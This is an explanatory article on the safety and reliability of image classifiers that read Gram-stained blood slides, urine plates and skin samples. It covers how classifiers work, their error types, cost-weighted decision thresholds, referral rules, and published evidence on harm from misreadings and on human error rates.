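# Safety and reliability of image classifiers that identify pathogens in clinical samples

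## How laboratories identify pathogens from images

A pathogen image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture of a patient's sample to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "Gram-negative rods" or "no bacteria". The picture may show a stained smear under a microscope, a scraping of skin, or a culture plate, a dish of agar jelly where microbes from the sample grow into visible colonies. Most current classifiers are neural networks, programs whose internal numbers developers adjust on labelled examples until the outputs match the labels. Technicians have read such pictures by eye for more than a century, and doctors choose antibiotics based on those readings, often a day before any other test identifies the microbe. A wrong reading can therefore lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug or none. How likely that is depends on the sample and on the later tests that might catch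 the mistake.

### Blood

When doctors suspect a bloodstream infection, they draw blood into a pair of bottles of nutrient broth, one with air and one without. An instrument keeps the bottles warm and flags any in which something starts to grow. Laboratories call a flagged bottle a positive blood culture. *When Hours Matter* (Corbella, Petazzoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that positive bottles at the San Matteo hospital in Pavia, Italy, were flagged after a median of 14 hours.

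A technician then spreads a few drops of the broth on a glass slide and applies the Gram stain. A purple dye soaks into every cell. Alcohol washes the dye out of bacteria with thin walls, and a red counterstain turns these bacteria, called Gram-negative, pink. Bacteria with thick walls, called Gram-positive, stay purple. Leaving the alcohol on too long turns Gram-positive bacteria pink, and rinsing it off too soon leaves Gram-negative bacteria purple.

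The technician reports a morphology class, which combines the cells' colour, shape and arrangement. "Gram-positive cocci in clusters" (round purple cells in bunches) points to staphylococci, cocci in chains to streptococci or enterococci, and Gram-negative rods to *E. coli* and its relatives, but the slide does not identify the species. The UK Health Security Agency's standard for this work, *Sepsis and systemic or disseminated infections* (2025), sets an ideal limit of two hours for releasing the result. Somebody usually telephones the ward with it. Wolk, Parrott and colleagues (2025), in *The American Society for Microbiology's evidence-based laboratory medicine practice guidelines*, call rapid results "meaningless" if the care team does not see them in time.

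By the time the laboratory calls with the Gram result, the patient is often on a broad antibiotic that the doctor chose by guesswork. The doctor can then add to it, narrow it or stop it. Corbella's team cites earlier work in which about a third of positive blood cultures led doctors to start or switch antibiotics based on the Gram result. Some of those calls are about skin bacteria that the needle carried into the bottle. Even if the person reading the slide reports such a contaminant correctly, the report may mislead the doctor.

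The technician also puts drops of the same broth on culture plates. Once colonies appear, mass spectrometry can identify the species from the masses of its proteins, and further tests show which drugs kill it. According to Wolk and colleagues, this conventional route takes 48 to 72 hours after the bottle signals growth. PCR panels, which detect microbial DNA directly in the broth, take under two hours but depend on the Gram-stained slide. *A novel framework for the automated characterization of Gram-stained blood culture slides* (McMahon, Tomita and colleagues, 2025) reports that laboratories use the Gram result either to choose between a Gram-positive and a Gram-negative panel or to check the panel's result before reporting it. A misread colour can therefore send the sample to the wrong panel. Culture can also fail, for example when pneumococci burst in the bottle and never grow on the plate.

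### Urine

Here the reader counts. A technician dips a calibrated loop holding 1 or 10 microlitres into the urine, spreads the liquid on a plate and incubates it for 16 to 24 hours. Each colony stands for roughly one living cell in the loopful, so

concentration = number of colonies ÷ volume spread.

With a 1-microlitre loop, each colony represents 1,000 bacteria per millilitre of urine, so 100 colonies represent 100,000. Laboratories have treated that level as a sign of infection since studies in the 1950s. Under UKHSA's *Investigation of urine* (2025), one kind of colony at that level means probable infection, and the laboratory tests the bacteria against antibiotics. Three or more kinds with none predominating suggest that the sample was contaminated, and the laboratory does no further testing. Lower counts can matter in some patients, and an empty plate from a 1-microlitre loop rules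 out only concentrations above about 1,000 per millilitre.

A day after the sample arrives, the laboratory reports the bacterial count and a provisional identity. Chromogenic agar makes identification easier because common species grow on it in different colours. The doctor compares the report with the patient's symptoms. Nottinghamshire Area Prescribing Committee's *Urine sampling and result interpretation guidelines* (2025) warns against treating every positive culture, since more than 30% of nursing-home residents have bacteria in their urine that cause no illness. Mass spectrometry can correct the provisional identity, but only a fresh sample can settle whether mixed growth was contamination. An antibiotic already in the urine may prevent bacteria from growing at all.

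### Skin

For ringworm and similar infections, the technician puts a scraping in potassium hydroxide, which dissolves the skin cells and leaves the branching threads of a fungus visible. Some laboratories add a fluorescent dye. According to Synnovis' *Microscopy and Culture*, patients at St Thomas' Hospital in London can wait for the microscopy result, while culture takes two to four weeks. A positive microscopy result supports antifungal treatment, and the culture then identifies the fungus, which may change the choice of drug. A British guide for general practitioners, *Fungal skin and nail infections* (2009), reports that microscopy finds 91% of positives. PCR is even more sensitive, at least for nails.

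A false positive is harder to correct in skin, nail and hair samples than in blood. Gloucestershire Hospitals' *Skin, nail and hair for mycology* treats positive microscopy as diagnostic even when nothing grows, so a negative culture would not correct the result if a reader mistook a cotton fibre for a fungus.

Laboratories test for leprosy with an acid-fast smear. The clinician makes small cuts in the earlobes, elbows and an active patch of skin, scrapes out tissue fluid and smears it on slides. The technician then applies a red dye that leprosy bacilli retain even when exposed to acid, and reports the result as a bacteriological index on a logarithmic scale from 0 (no bacilli in 100 microscope fields) to 6+ (more than 1,000 per field). Fróes, Sotto and colleagues (2026), in *Laboratory and functional tests in leprosy diagnosis*, explain that finding any bacilli confirms the disease and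 places the patient in the "multibacillary" category, which guides treatment. A negative smear does not rule out leprosy, because many patients carry too few bacilli to find. The bacillus does not grow on agar, so laboratories have to check smear results with biopsy and PCR, but PCR detects only 34% to 80% of cases with few bacilli.

Laboratories culture swabs on plates, as they do urine. They commonly use swabs to screen for MRSA, a staphylococcus resistant to standard penicillins, on agar that gives its colonies a distinctive colour. A technician reads the plate after incubation. The ward may isolate a carrier, and further tests confirm the species and its resistance.

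### Why laboratories want software

This reading takes trained people, and laboratories are short of them. *Digital holographic microscopy* (Smith, Boulanger and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade-long shortage of experienced staff for a test whose urgent results are due within an hour. Some of the researchers work for Macula Vision Systems, whose scanner they tested.

The other reason is that many bottles signal positive at night, and many laboratories are not staffed around the clock. In Pavia, about 55% of positive bottles signalled at night. In 2019, when the laboratory worked 12 hours a day, the median wait for a Gram result on those bottles was 7.5 hours. Once it had staff around the clock, the wait fell, eventually to 1.7 hours. *Comparative Assessment of Rapid Identification and Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing Methods* reports that staff at Keimyung University Dongsan Medical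 Center in South Korea read Gram stains twice a day, on weekdays only.

Pavia recovered those hours through staffing. A classifier takes over the reading, but someone still has to remove the bottle, make and stain the smear, and load the scanner, unless the laboratory automates those steps too.

### How a classifier reads a slide

Laboratories first scan a slide of the specimen. In the system that McMahon and colleagues built at Dartmouth, each pixel covers a quarter of a micrometre, so a staphylococcus spans about four pixels and one slide can fill several gigabytes. Because smears vary in thickness, parts of the image come out blurred. Smith and colleagues describe a lensless scanner that records the interference pattern the specimen makes in laser-like light, then computes a focused image.

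Next the program selects which fields to analyse, so bacteria in rejected areas have no effect on the result. McMahon's program divides the slide into squares about a millimetre across, keeps those with at least 15% stained material and drops the blurred ones, which leaves a median of 347 squares per slide. Smith's team trained a separate network to select fields, and it kept about half of the scanned area on average but only a tenth on some slides.

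A neural network then processes each selected field. The older design, the convolutional network, passes small filters over the image. Its first layers detect edges and spots, and later layers combine them into shapes. To train early systems of this type, developers marked bacteria by hand on thousands of small patches. A vision transformer divides the image into tiles and computes how much weight each tile should have in interpreting the others. McMahon and colleagues trained a vision transformer with only one label per slide. In both designs, the last layer produces a score for every class.

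Finally the program pools the fields. McMahon's takes the average: if *s*ᵣ(*c*) is the score of region *r* for class *c*, and the slide has *R* regions, then

*S*(*c*) = (1/*R*) × Σ *s*ᵣ(*c*),

and the output is the class with the highest *S*. This suits blood culture, because broth spreads bacteria fairly evenly across the smear. It suits scarce organisms badly. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and bacteria are visible in 10 regions out of 347. Those ten can raise the average for the right class by at most 10/347, or about 3 percentage points.

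A classifier gives its highest score to a class on its list, even when the slide shows something else. McMahon's list has five classes: Gram-positive cocci in clusters, Gram-positive cocci in pairs or chains, Gram-positive rods, Gram-negative rods, and no bacteria. The team left out yeasts, Gram-negative cocci and mixed infections because it had too few examples. In Pavia, technicians saw fungi in 7.1% of positive bottles and mixed organisms in 2.2%, so a program with McMahon's list would have no correct class for roughly one bottle in eleven. Smith's program has an extra output, "undefined", for other shapes, but every slide in the test belonged to one of its three named classes, so the study does not show whether that output catches yeasts.

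Plate readers work similarly, with a camera over the agar. DeYoung, Morales and Giglio (2022) warned in *Microbiology 2.0* that the lighting, camera angle and streaking method must stay as they were in development, because a change that people would hardly notice can spoil the result. All three were employees of LBT Innovations, the company behind the plate reader APAS.

### Reference standard, sensitivity and precision

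To measure how often a classifier is wrong, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the result treated as correct. For blood slides, this is usually what later grew in culture. The table is a confusion matrix that compares the outputs of Smith's program with that standard for 65 slides.

| What grew in culture | Output: Gram-negative rods | Output: cocci in clusters | Output: cocci in pairs or chains | Total |
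|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative rods | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Gram-positive cocci in clusters | 1 | 40 | 1 | 42 |
| Gram-positive cocci in pairs or chains | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | 42 | 7 | 65 |

Sensitivity, calculated across a row, is the share of samples in a class that the test correctly assigns to that class. For cocci in chains, it is 6 out of 8, or 75%. Precision, calculated down a column, is the share of the test's assignments to a class that are correct. For chains, it is 6 out of 7, or 86%.

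Precision depends on how common the class is. If the same eight chain slides were mixed with 168 cluster slides instead of 42, and the error rates stayed the same, the program would wrongly output "chains" four times instead of once. Precision would drop to 6 out of 10, while sensitivity would stay at 75%. A precision figure from one hospital may therefore not hold in another.

The matrix also omits 12 slides that the program's quality check rejected before classification. A working laboratory would send these slides to a person, a step called referral, and a program that refers its hard slides will look better on the rest. The reference standard is also sometimes open to dispute. For culture plates, it may be another reader's opinion, and DeYoung and colleagues cite a study in which microbiologists reading blood agar agreed on the colonies only 87.5% of the time.

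### Six kinds of error

1. Wrong colour. The program reports Gram-positive bacteria as Gram-negative or the reverse, perhaps because the alcohol stayed on too long or too briefly. Three of the five errors in the matrix are of this kind.

2. Wrong shape. The colour is right but the form or arrangement is not, as when clusters come out as chains. The other two errors belong here. Short rods and pairs of cocci also look alike when the image is too coarse.

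3. Missed organism. The output is "no bacteria" or "negative" although a pathogen is present, a false negative. Sparse bacteria, rejected fields and averaging all make this likelier, and pink bacteria are hard to see against a pink background.

4. Organism reported where there is none, a false positive. Blood culture instruments sometimes signal without any growth, for example when the blood holds very many white cells. McMahon and colleagues cite a range of 1% to 10%, so slides with nothing to find reach the reader regularly, and debris or specks of dye can pass for bacteria.

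5. Missed second organism. A program that gives each slide one class cannot report two. People miss them as well: Pavia's technicians saw mixed organisms in 2.2% of positive bottles, whereas identification after culture found them in 10.7%, a figure that excludes contaminants. Part of that gap is beyond any reader of slides, since two species of Gram-negative rod can look identical.

6. Wrong species. This arises mainly on culture plates, where the colour of a colony suggests a name, and with skin fungi. DeYoung and colleagues doubted in 2022 that software would name organisms reliably from a plate without a confirming test, and expected the most trouble on agar that does not colour the colonies.

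## Why some wrong answers cost more than others

Accuracy, the most common measure of a classifier, is the share of all its answers that are right. It gives equal weight to a missed organism (a false negative) and an organism reported where there is none (a false positive). Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that this equal weighting rarely fits a medical decision. A patient who goes a day without treatment for a bloodstream infection usually faces a greater risk of harm than one who takes an unneeded antibiotic for a day.

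Decision theory turns that judgement into a rule for choosing the answer, based on the probability that a pathogen is present and a cost for each kind of mistake. The costs can be in any unit, as long as they all use the same one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which set out the rule for machine learning, mentions wasted time and severity of illness as well as money.

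### The threshold for "positive"

Let p be the probability, given the image, that the sample contains a pathogen. Let C_FN be the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive, and let right answers cost nothing. A "negative" answer is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. A "positive" answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. "Positive" is the cheaper answer when

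(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a pathogen is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should answer "positive" whenever the probability that the pathogen is present exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. Even a sample that is 95% likely to be clean should then be called positive. Only the ratio matters, so making both errors twice as bad leaves the threshold unchanged. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Elkan notes that standard learning methods, which aim for accuracy, use 50% by default.

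All this assumes that p is a true probability, but a classifier's confidence score often is not. The scores do not have to be accurate everywhere, though. Flores and colleagues observe that a single threshold works as long as each sample's score and true probability fall on the same side of it.

### More than two answers

A slide reader chooses among several classes, and each way of confusing two of them has its own cost. The rule becomes

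expected cost of answer *i* = Σⱼ P(*j*) × C(*i*, *j*),

where P(*j*) is the probability that the true class is *j*, and C(*i*, *j*) is the cost of answering *i* when the truth is *j*. The software should give the answer with the lowest total. The table works through one slide with invented probabilities and costs.

| Answer | Cost if no bacteria (60% likely) | Cost if cocci in clusters (25%) | Cost if Gram-negative rods (15%) | Expected cost |
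|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bacteria | 0 | 30 | 100 | 22.5 |
| Cocci in clusters | 5 | 0 | 80 | 15 |
| Gram-negative rods | 5 | 20 | 0 | 8 |

Missing clusters is less harmful than missing rods here because many clusters are skin contaminants. Mistaking rods for clusters is nearly as harmful as missing the rods entirely, because the doctor may switch to a drug such as vancomycin, which does not work on Gram-negative bacteria. When the errors are weighted by these harms, the most likely class is the answer with the highest expected harm, and the least likely class has the lowest.

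Elkan describes the principle as acting as if one class were true even though another is more probable, and gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. This works less well for a laboratory than for a bank, because a doctor takes "Gram-negative rods" as a description of the slide, and for this slide that description has an 85% chance of being wrong. Believing it, the doctor might stop the drug that was controlling a staphylococcal infection. It is more sensible to have a person examine such a slide.

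Someone also has to fill in the table. A program with five classes, like McMahon's, can make 20 different mistakes, and each needs a penalty.

### When to refer

Suppose that referral costs c, which covers the technician's time and the delay, and that the technician is always right. The software should release an answer only if its expected cost is below c. That gives two thresholds:

- release "negative" if p < c / C_FN
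- release "positive" if p > 1 − c / C_FP

With C_FN = 100, C_FP = 5 and c = 1, the software releases a negative when the probability that the pathogen is present is below 1%, releases a positive when it is above 80%, and refers everything in between. If it could not refer, it would have to release those samples too, as negative below a single threshold of 4.8% and positive above it.

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain if all errors carry the same penalty. Under his rule, as restated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a program with a penalty of 1 for each error and 0.2 for each referral should answer only when its estimated probability that the pathogen is present is below 20% or above 80%, and refer the sample otherwise. If false positives and false negatives carry different penalties, the two thresholds are no longer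 symmetric around 50%. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) gives the general formulas.

Doctors have a similar rule. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) advised withholding treatment when the probability of disease is below one threshold, treating without further tests when it is above another, and testing only in between. For a classifier, referral to a technician takes the place of the test. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan argues that the usual derivation makes the middle zone too narrow because it treats every test result as yes or no, when many are graded. A technician at the microscope can also give a graded result, such as "possible rods, repeat the smear", so referral may be worth somewhat more than the usual derivation implies.

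The cost of referral depends on the time of day. If it rises to 3 because the slide must wait for the morning shift, the threshold for releasing a negative rises to 3% and the threshold for releasing a positive falls to 40%. At a cost of about 4.8 the two thresholds meet, and referral is no longer worthwhile. Waiting also harms infected patients more than others, so a fuller model would let c rise with p. If technicians miss 1% of the pathogens referred to them, the cost of referral rises from 1 to 1 + p. The threshold for releasing a positive then drops from 80% to 67%, while the threshold for a negative hardly moves.

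### What "none" means when nearly every bottle is positive

Even accurate software can give unreliable "none" answers when few bottles are free of organisms, because precision depends on how common a class is. In an invented example, an instrument flags 10,000 blood bottles, of which 9,800 hold organisms. The software wrongly labels 2% of those "none" (196 bottles) and correctly labels 90% of the 200 bottles without organisms "none" (180 bottles), so a "none" answer is wrong about half the time.

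Only the share of empty samples varies in the next table; the software is the same throughout. The first three rows span the range that McMahon's team cites for blood bottles. The share in the last row is closer to that of a run of urine plates, most of which grow nothing of interest.

| Samples with no organism, out of 10,000 | Wrong "none" answers | Right "none" answers | Share of "none" answers that are wrong |
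|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 198 | 90 | 69% |
| 200 | 196 | 180 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 180 | 900 | 17% |
| 7,000 | 60 | 6,300 | 0.9% |

Only the last row falls below the 1% limit for releasing a negative. In the original case, releasing all 376 "none" answers would incur a loss of 196 × 100 = 19,600 units, compared with 376 for sending them all to a technician. The software's high accuracy hides this problem. It is right on 97.8% of the bottles, but a program that always answered "bacteria" would be right on 98%.

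The same arithmetic affects the scores. Developers often train on roughly equal numbers of each class, because rare classes would otherwise have too few examples. Elkan shows how to correct the probability for a new setting, and the correction is simplest in odds:

odds in use = odds from the classifier × (odds of bacteria among samples in use ÷ odds of bacteria among training samples).

Suppose a program trained on equal numbers of slides with and without bacteria gives a slide a 10% probability of having bacteria, or odds of 1 to 9. In a laboratory where 98% of bottles hold organisms, the odds of bacteria before anyone looks at the slide are 49 to 1. Multiplying the two gives corrected odds of 49 to 9, a probability of 84%. This correction holds only if slides within each class look the same in the laboratory as in the training data. A laboratory that does not know its own share of empty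 bottles can follow Flores and colleagues, who set lower and upper bounds on that share and average the software's performance across the range.

### The cost of a missed bloodstream infection

The costs of 100 and 5 are made up. Researchers cannot ethically assign patients to delayed treatment, so evidence about the real costs is indirect and comes from comparing patients whose first drugs worked against the organism with patients whose first drugs did not. Ohnuma, Chihara and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Association of Appropriate Empirical Antimicrobial Therapy With In-Hospital Mortality*, using records of 32,100 patients with bloodstream infections in 183 US hospitals. They counted treatment as effective if, on the day of the blood draw or the day after, the patient received a drug that worked against the organism.

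| Organism | Patients with effective early treatment | Deaths in hospital, effective | Deaths in hospital, ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-negative rods | 94.4% | 12.8% | 20.7% |
| Gram-positive cocci | 97.0% | 14.8% | 21.1% |
| *Candida* (a yeast) | 65.1% | 23.7% | 34.3% |

The first column matters as much as the other two because most patients are already on a drug that works when the bottle signals, so a false "none" does them little harm unless the doctor stops treatment because of it. Missing 1,000 slides of Gram-negative rods would lead to about 4 extra deaths (5.6% of patients times a difference of 7.9 percentage points). Missing 1,000 slides of *Candida*, which McMahon's program cannot report, would lead to about 37. These estimates assume that the doctor leaves treatment unchanged, that a correct report would have put every inadequately treated patient on the right drug, and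 that the drug accounts for the whole difference in deaths.

The estimate for rods depends heavily on the hospital. The review *When might we consider using the newer β-lactam agents as empirical therapy* (2026) puts the share of septic patients whose first drug is ineffective at about 20% to 40%. The same calculation then gives 16 to 32 deaths.

Researchers disagree about whether the drug accounts for the whole difference. *Effects of Inappropriate Administration of Empirical Antibiotics on Mortality in Adults* (Hung, Lee and Ko, 2022) pooled 198 studies and found that the odds of death roughly doubled when the first drug was ineffective. But results varied widely between studies, and patients given ineffective drugs differ from other patients in more than their treatment. Doctors give the broadest drugs to the sickest patients, which makes effective treatment look worse than it is. Resistant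 bacteria are more common in people who have spent time in hospital, which has the opposite effect. *Appropriate empirical antibiotic therapy and mortality* (2019) found no link between appropriate treatment and 30-day deaths after adjusting for such differences, and attributed the conflicting results in the literature to those differences.

A quick, correct slide report helps a patient less when there is no good drug to switch to. *Early best available antibiotic therapy for multidrug-resistant gram-negative bloodstream infections* (Mezzadri, Tan and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,412 adults in 19 Asian countries and weighted the data to imitate a randomised trial. Of the patients who received the recommended drug within about a day of the blood draw, 18.5% died within two weeks, compared with 25.6% of the others. The benefit was clear for bacteria that carbapenems, a class of powerful antibiotics,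 can still kill. It was uncertain for carbapenem-resistant bacteria, for which most patients received older and more toxic drugs.

*Time to Effective Antibiotic Therapy and Clinical Outcomes in Bloodstream Infections* (Sahlström Månsson, Askemyr and Mellhammar, 2026) covers 644 patients in southern Sweden with resistant Gram-negative infections. Nearly half went more than 24 hours without an effective drug, with a median wait of 42 hours. Of these patients, 6.6% died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of those treated promptly, a difference that could be due to chance. About three quarters of the infections had started in the urinary tract, and septic shock was rare. Hung and colleagues likewise found no clear effect in patients whose infection came from the urinary tract, or in the three small studies of patients outside intensive care. The evidence therefore strongly supports a high C_FN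 for severely ill patients, but only weakly for stable patients with a urinary infection.

The evidence that delayed treatment makes yeast infections deadlier has become less certain. *Timing of antibiotic therapy in the ICU*, a 2021 review, describes an earlier study of 157 patients in which starting antifungals 12 hours or more after the blood draw was associated with about twice the odds of death. *Early adequate empiric antifungal therapy and 28-day mortality in ICU patients* (Wozniak, Tabah and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from early treatment among 272 intensive-care patients with *Candida* in the blood. Of those treated properly within two days, 40.9% died, against 37.0% of the rest. However, the early group was sicker at the outset, the study left out patients who died in the first two days, and it could have been too small to detect a real benefit. The result weakens the case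 for giving antifungals to everyone on suspicion, but it is a poor reason to tolerate software that overlooks yeast on a slide, because once yeast has been seen, the doctor no longer has to guess.

A misread slide harms the patient only if it affects what the doctor does next. Uehara, Yagoshi and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of reporting gram stain results from blood culture bottles*, followed 482 episodes in which the laboratory reported a likely group of bacteria as well as the stain result. Doctors started or changed to suitable drugs more often after a report of staphylococci or *Pseudomonas* than after one of streptococci or the *E. coli* family. The worst remaining problem was that readers mistook *Acinetobacter* for a member of the *E. coli* family. Both are Gram-negative, so a test that scores only the stain's colour would count that reading as correct.

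### The cost of needless treatment

Antibiotics harm some of the people who take them. Ohnuma and colleagues list allergic reactions, kidney injury, low platelet counts and bowel infection with *Clostridioides difficile*. Widespread use also promotes resistance, which largely harms other patients.

*Delayed Recognition of a Positive Blood Culture* (Doernberg, 2017) reports that about 40% of positive blood cultures are contaminants. Contaminated cultures are associated with longer hospital stays, higher bills and more antibiotic use. Software that reports bacteria in a bottle that has none sets off the same chain of events, but nothing then grows on the plate, which gives the doctor a reason to stop the antibiotic within a day or two.

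Needless antifungal treatment is common too. Wozniak's team cites a survey in which 7.5% of intensive-care patients were on antifungals, and about two thirds of those patients had no documented invasive fungal infection. The drugs can be toxic and expensive, and they favour resistant species.

With urine samples, the main danger is treating harmless bacteria, which many nursing-home residents carry. Antibiotics don't help these people and can cause side effects. Doernberg cites the Society for Healthcare Epidemiology of America, which recommends against culturing urine or blood from patients who have no signs of infection, because false positives lead to overtreatment. A plate reader that overcounts colonies adds to this problem. One that misses a real infection in a patient with symptoms may prolong the illness, although a doctor who sees the symptoms can treat the patient without waiting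 for the result.

Errors in classifying skin samples cause harm slowly. If the software misses ringworm, the patient may wait weeks for the culture, and a steroid cream prescribed in the meantime for supposed eczema can help the fungus spread. If it mistakes a fibre for a fungus, someone with eczema or psoriasis gets an antifungal that does nothing. Neither error is likely to kill, and the difference in harm between them is probably much smaller than it is for blood samples. Both kinds of error are more serious with leprosy, because untreated disease damages nerves and a false positive smear can commit a healthy person to months of treatment. In MRSA screening, much of the harm from a missed case falls on patients in neighbouring beds.

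### Where the balance tips the other way

Doernberg describes a 58-year-old woman with advanced breast cancer who came to hospital with diarrhoea and tested positive for *C. difficile*. One of her two blood cultures then showed Gram-positive rods. Just over 80% of cultures with that result are contaminants, so the probability of a real infection was a little under 20%. By the threshold formula, waiting is better at 20% if a missed infection does less than four times as much harm as needless treatment. More antibiotics can make *C. difficile* worse, and the woman was improving. Doernberg judged that sending her home untreated would have been reasonable if the species had still been unknown.

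The bacterium was *Listeria*, which needs treatment. The laboratory had identified it by the day the patient left, but her doctors did not find out in time. They later called her back and treated her, and she did well. A choice can have the lower expected cost and still turn out badly, which is one reason to judge a threshold on many patients.

For an elderly person with no symptoms and a positive urine plate, needless treatment can even do more harm than a missed infection. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold for "positive" rises to 67%. Software tuned to catch every pathogen would do such patients more harm than good.

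### Whether one number can stand for the cost

These examples support the objection that any single figure for C_FN will be wrong for most patients. A miss does more harm to a patient in septic shock than to one with a mild urinary infection, and the laboratory often does not know which kind of patient a slide came from.

A developer who doesn't specify how bad each error is still makes that judgment implicitly, because every threshold t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The default threshold of 50% treats the two as equally bad, which is among the least defensible choices for blood samples. Elkan's framework also allows the weight of an error to vary from case to case. For example, a bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the amount of that payment.

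The exact value of C_FN often makes no difference. With c fixed at 1, raising C_FN from 20 to 500 lowers the limit for releasing a negative from 5% to 0.2%. In the blood example, "none" is wrong 52% of the time, so every value in that range leads to referral. In the urine-like example, "none" is wrong 0.94% of the time, so the software may release the negative if C_FN is 100 but should refer it if C_FN is 110. A laboratory needs to debate the exact value in cases like this one.

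Where it does matter, the laboratory can set different thresholds for different specimens and wards. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that if the probabilities are sound, a user can move the threshold to suit new costs without retraining the program. Flores and colleagues prefer this to one fixed standard, though they concede that uncertain costs lead to formulas that are hard to compute and interpret. Somebody still has to weigh one patient's kidney injury against another's delayed treatment, and the mathematics can't determine who should do this.

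### Very major and major errors

Microbiologists already grade errors by harm when they test bacteria against antibiotics. A very major error is a result of "susceptible" for a resistant bacterium, so the doctor may give a drug that will not work. A major error is a result of "resistant" for a susceptible bacterium, so the doctor avoids a drug that would have worked and picks another, perhaps a broader or more toxic one. US regulators have traditionally set a stricter limit for very major errors than for major ones.

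Yoo, Han and colleagues (2021) used these categories in *Clinical performance of ASTA SepsiPrep kit in direct bacterial identification*, a trial of a kit that lets laboratories test bacteria straight from the blood bottle. Across 1,886 pairings of a bacterium with a drug, the kit agreed with the standard method about 98% of the time. Of the 44 disagreements, 30 were minor errors, one was major and 13 were very major. So 13 of the 14 serious errors were of the more dangerous kind, which the overall agreement rate does not show. The team also calculated the very major error rate across all pairings, including those where the bacterium was susceptible and the error could not occur. This makes the rate look lower than it is among resistant bacteria.

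Five of the 13 involved one drug, teicoplanin, tested on just 20 enterococci. Yoo and colleagues concluded that laboratories should confirm teicoplanin results with a second test. A laboratory could use the same selective referral for "no bacteria" results from flagged blood bottles.

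## What happened to patients when people misread slides

Technicians misread about one blood slide in a hundred, based on comparisons of laboratories' first reports with what later grew in culture. This error rate is the baseline for any classifier meant to do the same work. Case reports describe how some misreadings affected patients, and often explain why the slide was misleading.

### How often people misread blood slides

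Schifman, Meier and Souers (2015), in *Timeliness and accuracy of reporting preliminary blood culture results*, collected figures from 64 laboratories in a College of American Pathologists survey. Each laboratory compared up to 100 of its own first reports on positive blood cultures with the final results. Of the 5,021 first reports, 98.8% matched the final result. Most of the errors were in two kinds of sample. Laboratories got 22 of 106 mixed cultures wrong (20.8%) and 20 of 335 cultures of Gram-positive rods (6.0%), compared with 17 of about 4,600 other cultures (0.4%).

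A fair comparison with software depends on which slides the software has to read. McMahon's team left out mixed infections, and without them the human error rate in this survey falls from 1.2% to about 0.75%.

Readers miss the second organism in a mixed smear partly because the first is so easy to see. According to *No micro mediocrity*, a list of tips in the laboratory trade magazine MLO, purple bacteria "pop out", while the smaller, paler Gram-negatives beside them often go unnoticed.

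### Other specimens and culture plates

Slides from wounds, sputum and similar specimens are harder to read because they also contain the patient's own cells and often harmless bacteria. *Multicenter Assessment of Gram Stain Error Rates* (Samuel, Balada-Llasat and colleagues, 2016) examined 6,115 non-blood specimens at four large medical centres. Stain and culture results differed for 5% of them. In 58% of those cases, the reader had reported no organisms but the culture grew a significant amount. In the rest, the reader had reported organisms that did not grow in culture.

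The team then re-examined the slides that were still available and attributed only 63 of 263 disagreements (24%) to the reader. Poor specimens and badly made smears also cause disagreements, and bacteria killed by an antibiotic can appear on a slide without growing in culture. If the same proportion held for all the disagreements, a flawless reader would still have disagreed with culture almost 4% of the time. An evaluator who scores software against culture alone would count all of those disagreements as software errors.

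The error rate ranged from 0.4% at one centre to 2.7% at another, so a program that matched the staff at the second centre could be much worse than the staff at the first. These rates may be too low, because the team reviewed only slides that disagreed with culture. *Evaluation of Gram Stain Error Rates of Clinical Specimens* (Sajjad, Zaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a much higher rate from Pakistan, 29 errors in 300 specimens, but 14 of those were technical. In four more, the first culture had missed bacteria that do not grow in air.

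In *Internal quality assurance in diagnostic microbiology*, Scherz, Durussel and Greub (2017) tested whether a laboratory would get the same result if it examined a sample twice. Head technicians in Lausanne secretly resubmitted samples under different identities. Of 81 pairs of Gram stain results, 13 (16%) differed in a way that could have mattered to the patient. The reviewers thought reading or reporting mistakes might explain eight of these, and uneven samples or staining could explain the others. The technicians had generally picked samples they expected to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary work is probably lower.

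People disagree about culture plates too. Glasson, Hill and colleagues (2016), in *Observations on Variations in Manual Reading of Cultures*, had three microbiologists independently read each of 10,077 urine cultures. Some of the authors worked for LBT Innovations, whose plate reader the trials were meant to evaluate. Of 30,231 decisions on whether a culture needed further work, 1,100 (3.6%) went against the majority, and slightly more than half of those were negatives that the other two readers had called positive. The true error rate could be higher, because when two readers made the same mistake, the study treated them as right and the third reader as wrong.

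### When the slide seems empty

A report of "no organisms" from a flagged blood culture bottle is unreliable even when an experienced person gives it. Attaway, Smith and Rhoads (2024), in *Another way?*, reviewed a year of adult blood cultures at a US laboratory. Instruments had flagged 20,129 cultures, and technicians saw no organisms on the Gram stain in 601 of them. The laboratory restains such samples with the Wayson stain, a one-step mixture of dyes that turns microbes deep blue whatever their Gram type.

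After the team set aside 50 quality-control and similar samples, 551 remained. The second stain showed organisms in 76 of them. Another 61 showed none with either stain but grew organisms, and 414 grew nothing. Technicians had therefore overlooked organisms in only about 0.7% of the cultures that contained them, but their first negative result was wrong 25% of the time (137 of 551). When the second stain was also negative, the result was still wrong 13% of the time.

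Both figures are far above the 1% limit that the earlier worked example used for releasing a negative. The laboratory could tolerate them because it did not treat "none" as final. Staff spread the broth on plates and put the bottle back in the instrument. Software that released "none" automatically would need the same backup, and the ward would need to know that the answer was provisional.

| Organism | Missed by Gram stain, seen with Wayson | Missed by both stains |
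|---|---|---|
| *Candida* yeasts | 8 | 30 |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | 5 | 6 |
| Streptococci | 5 | 9 |
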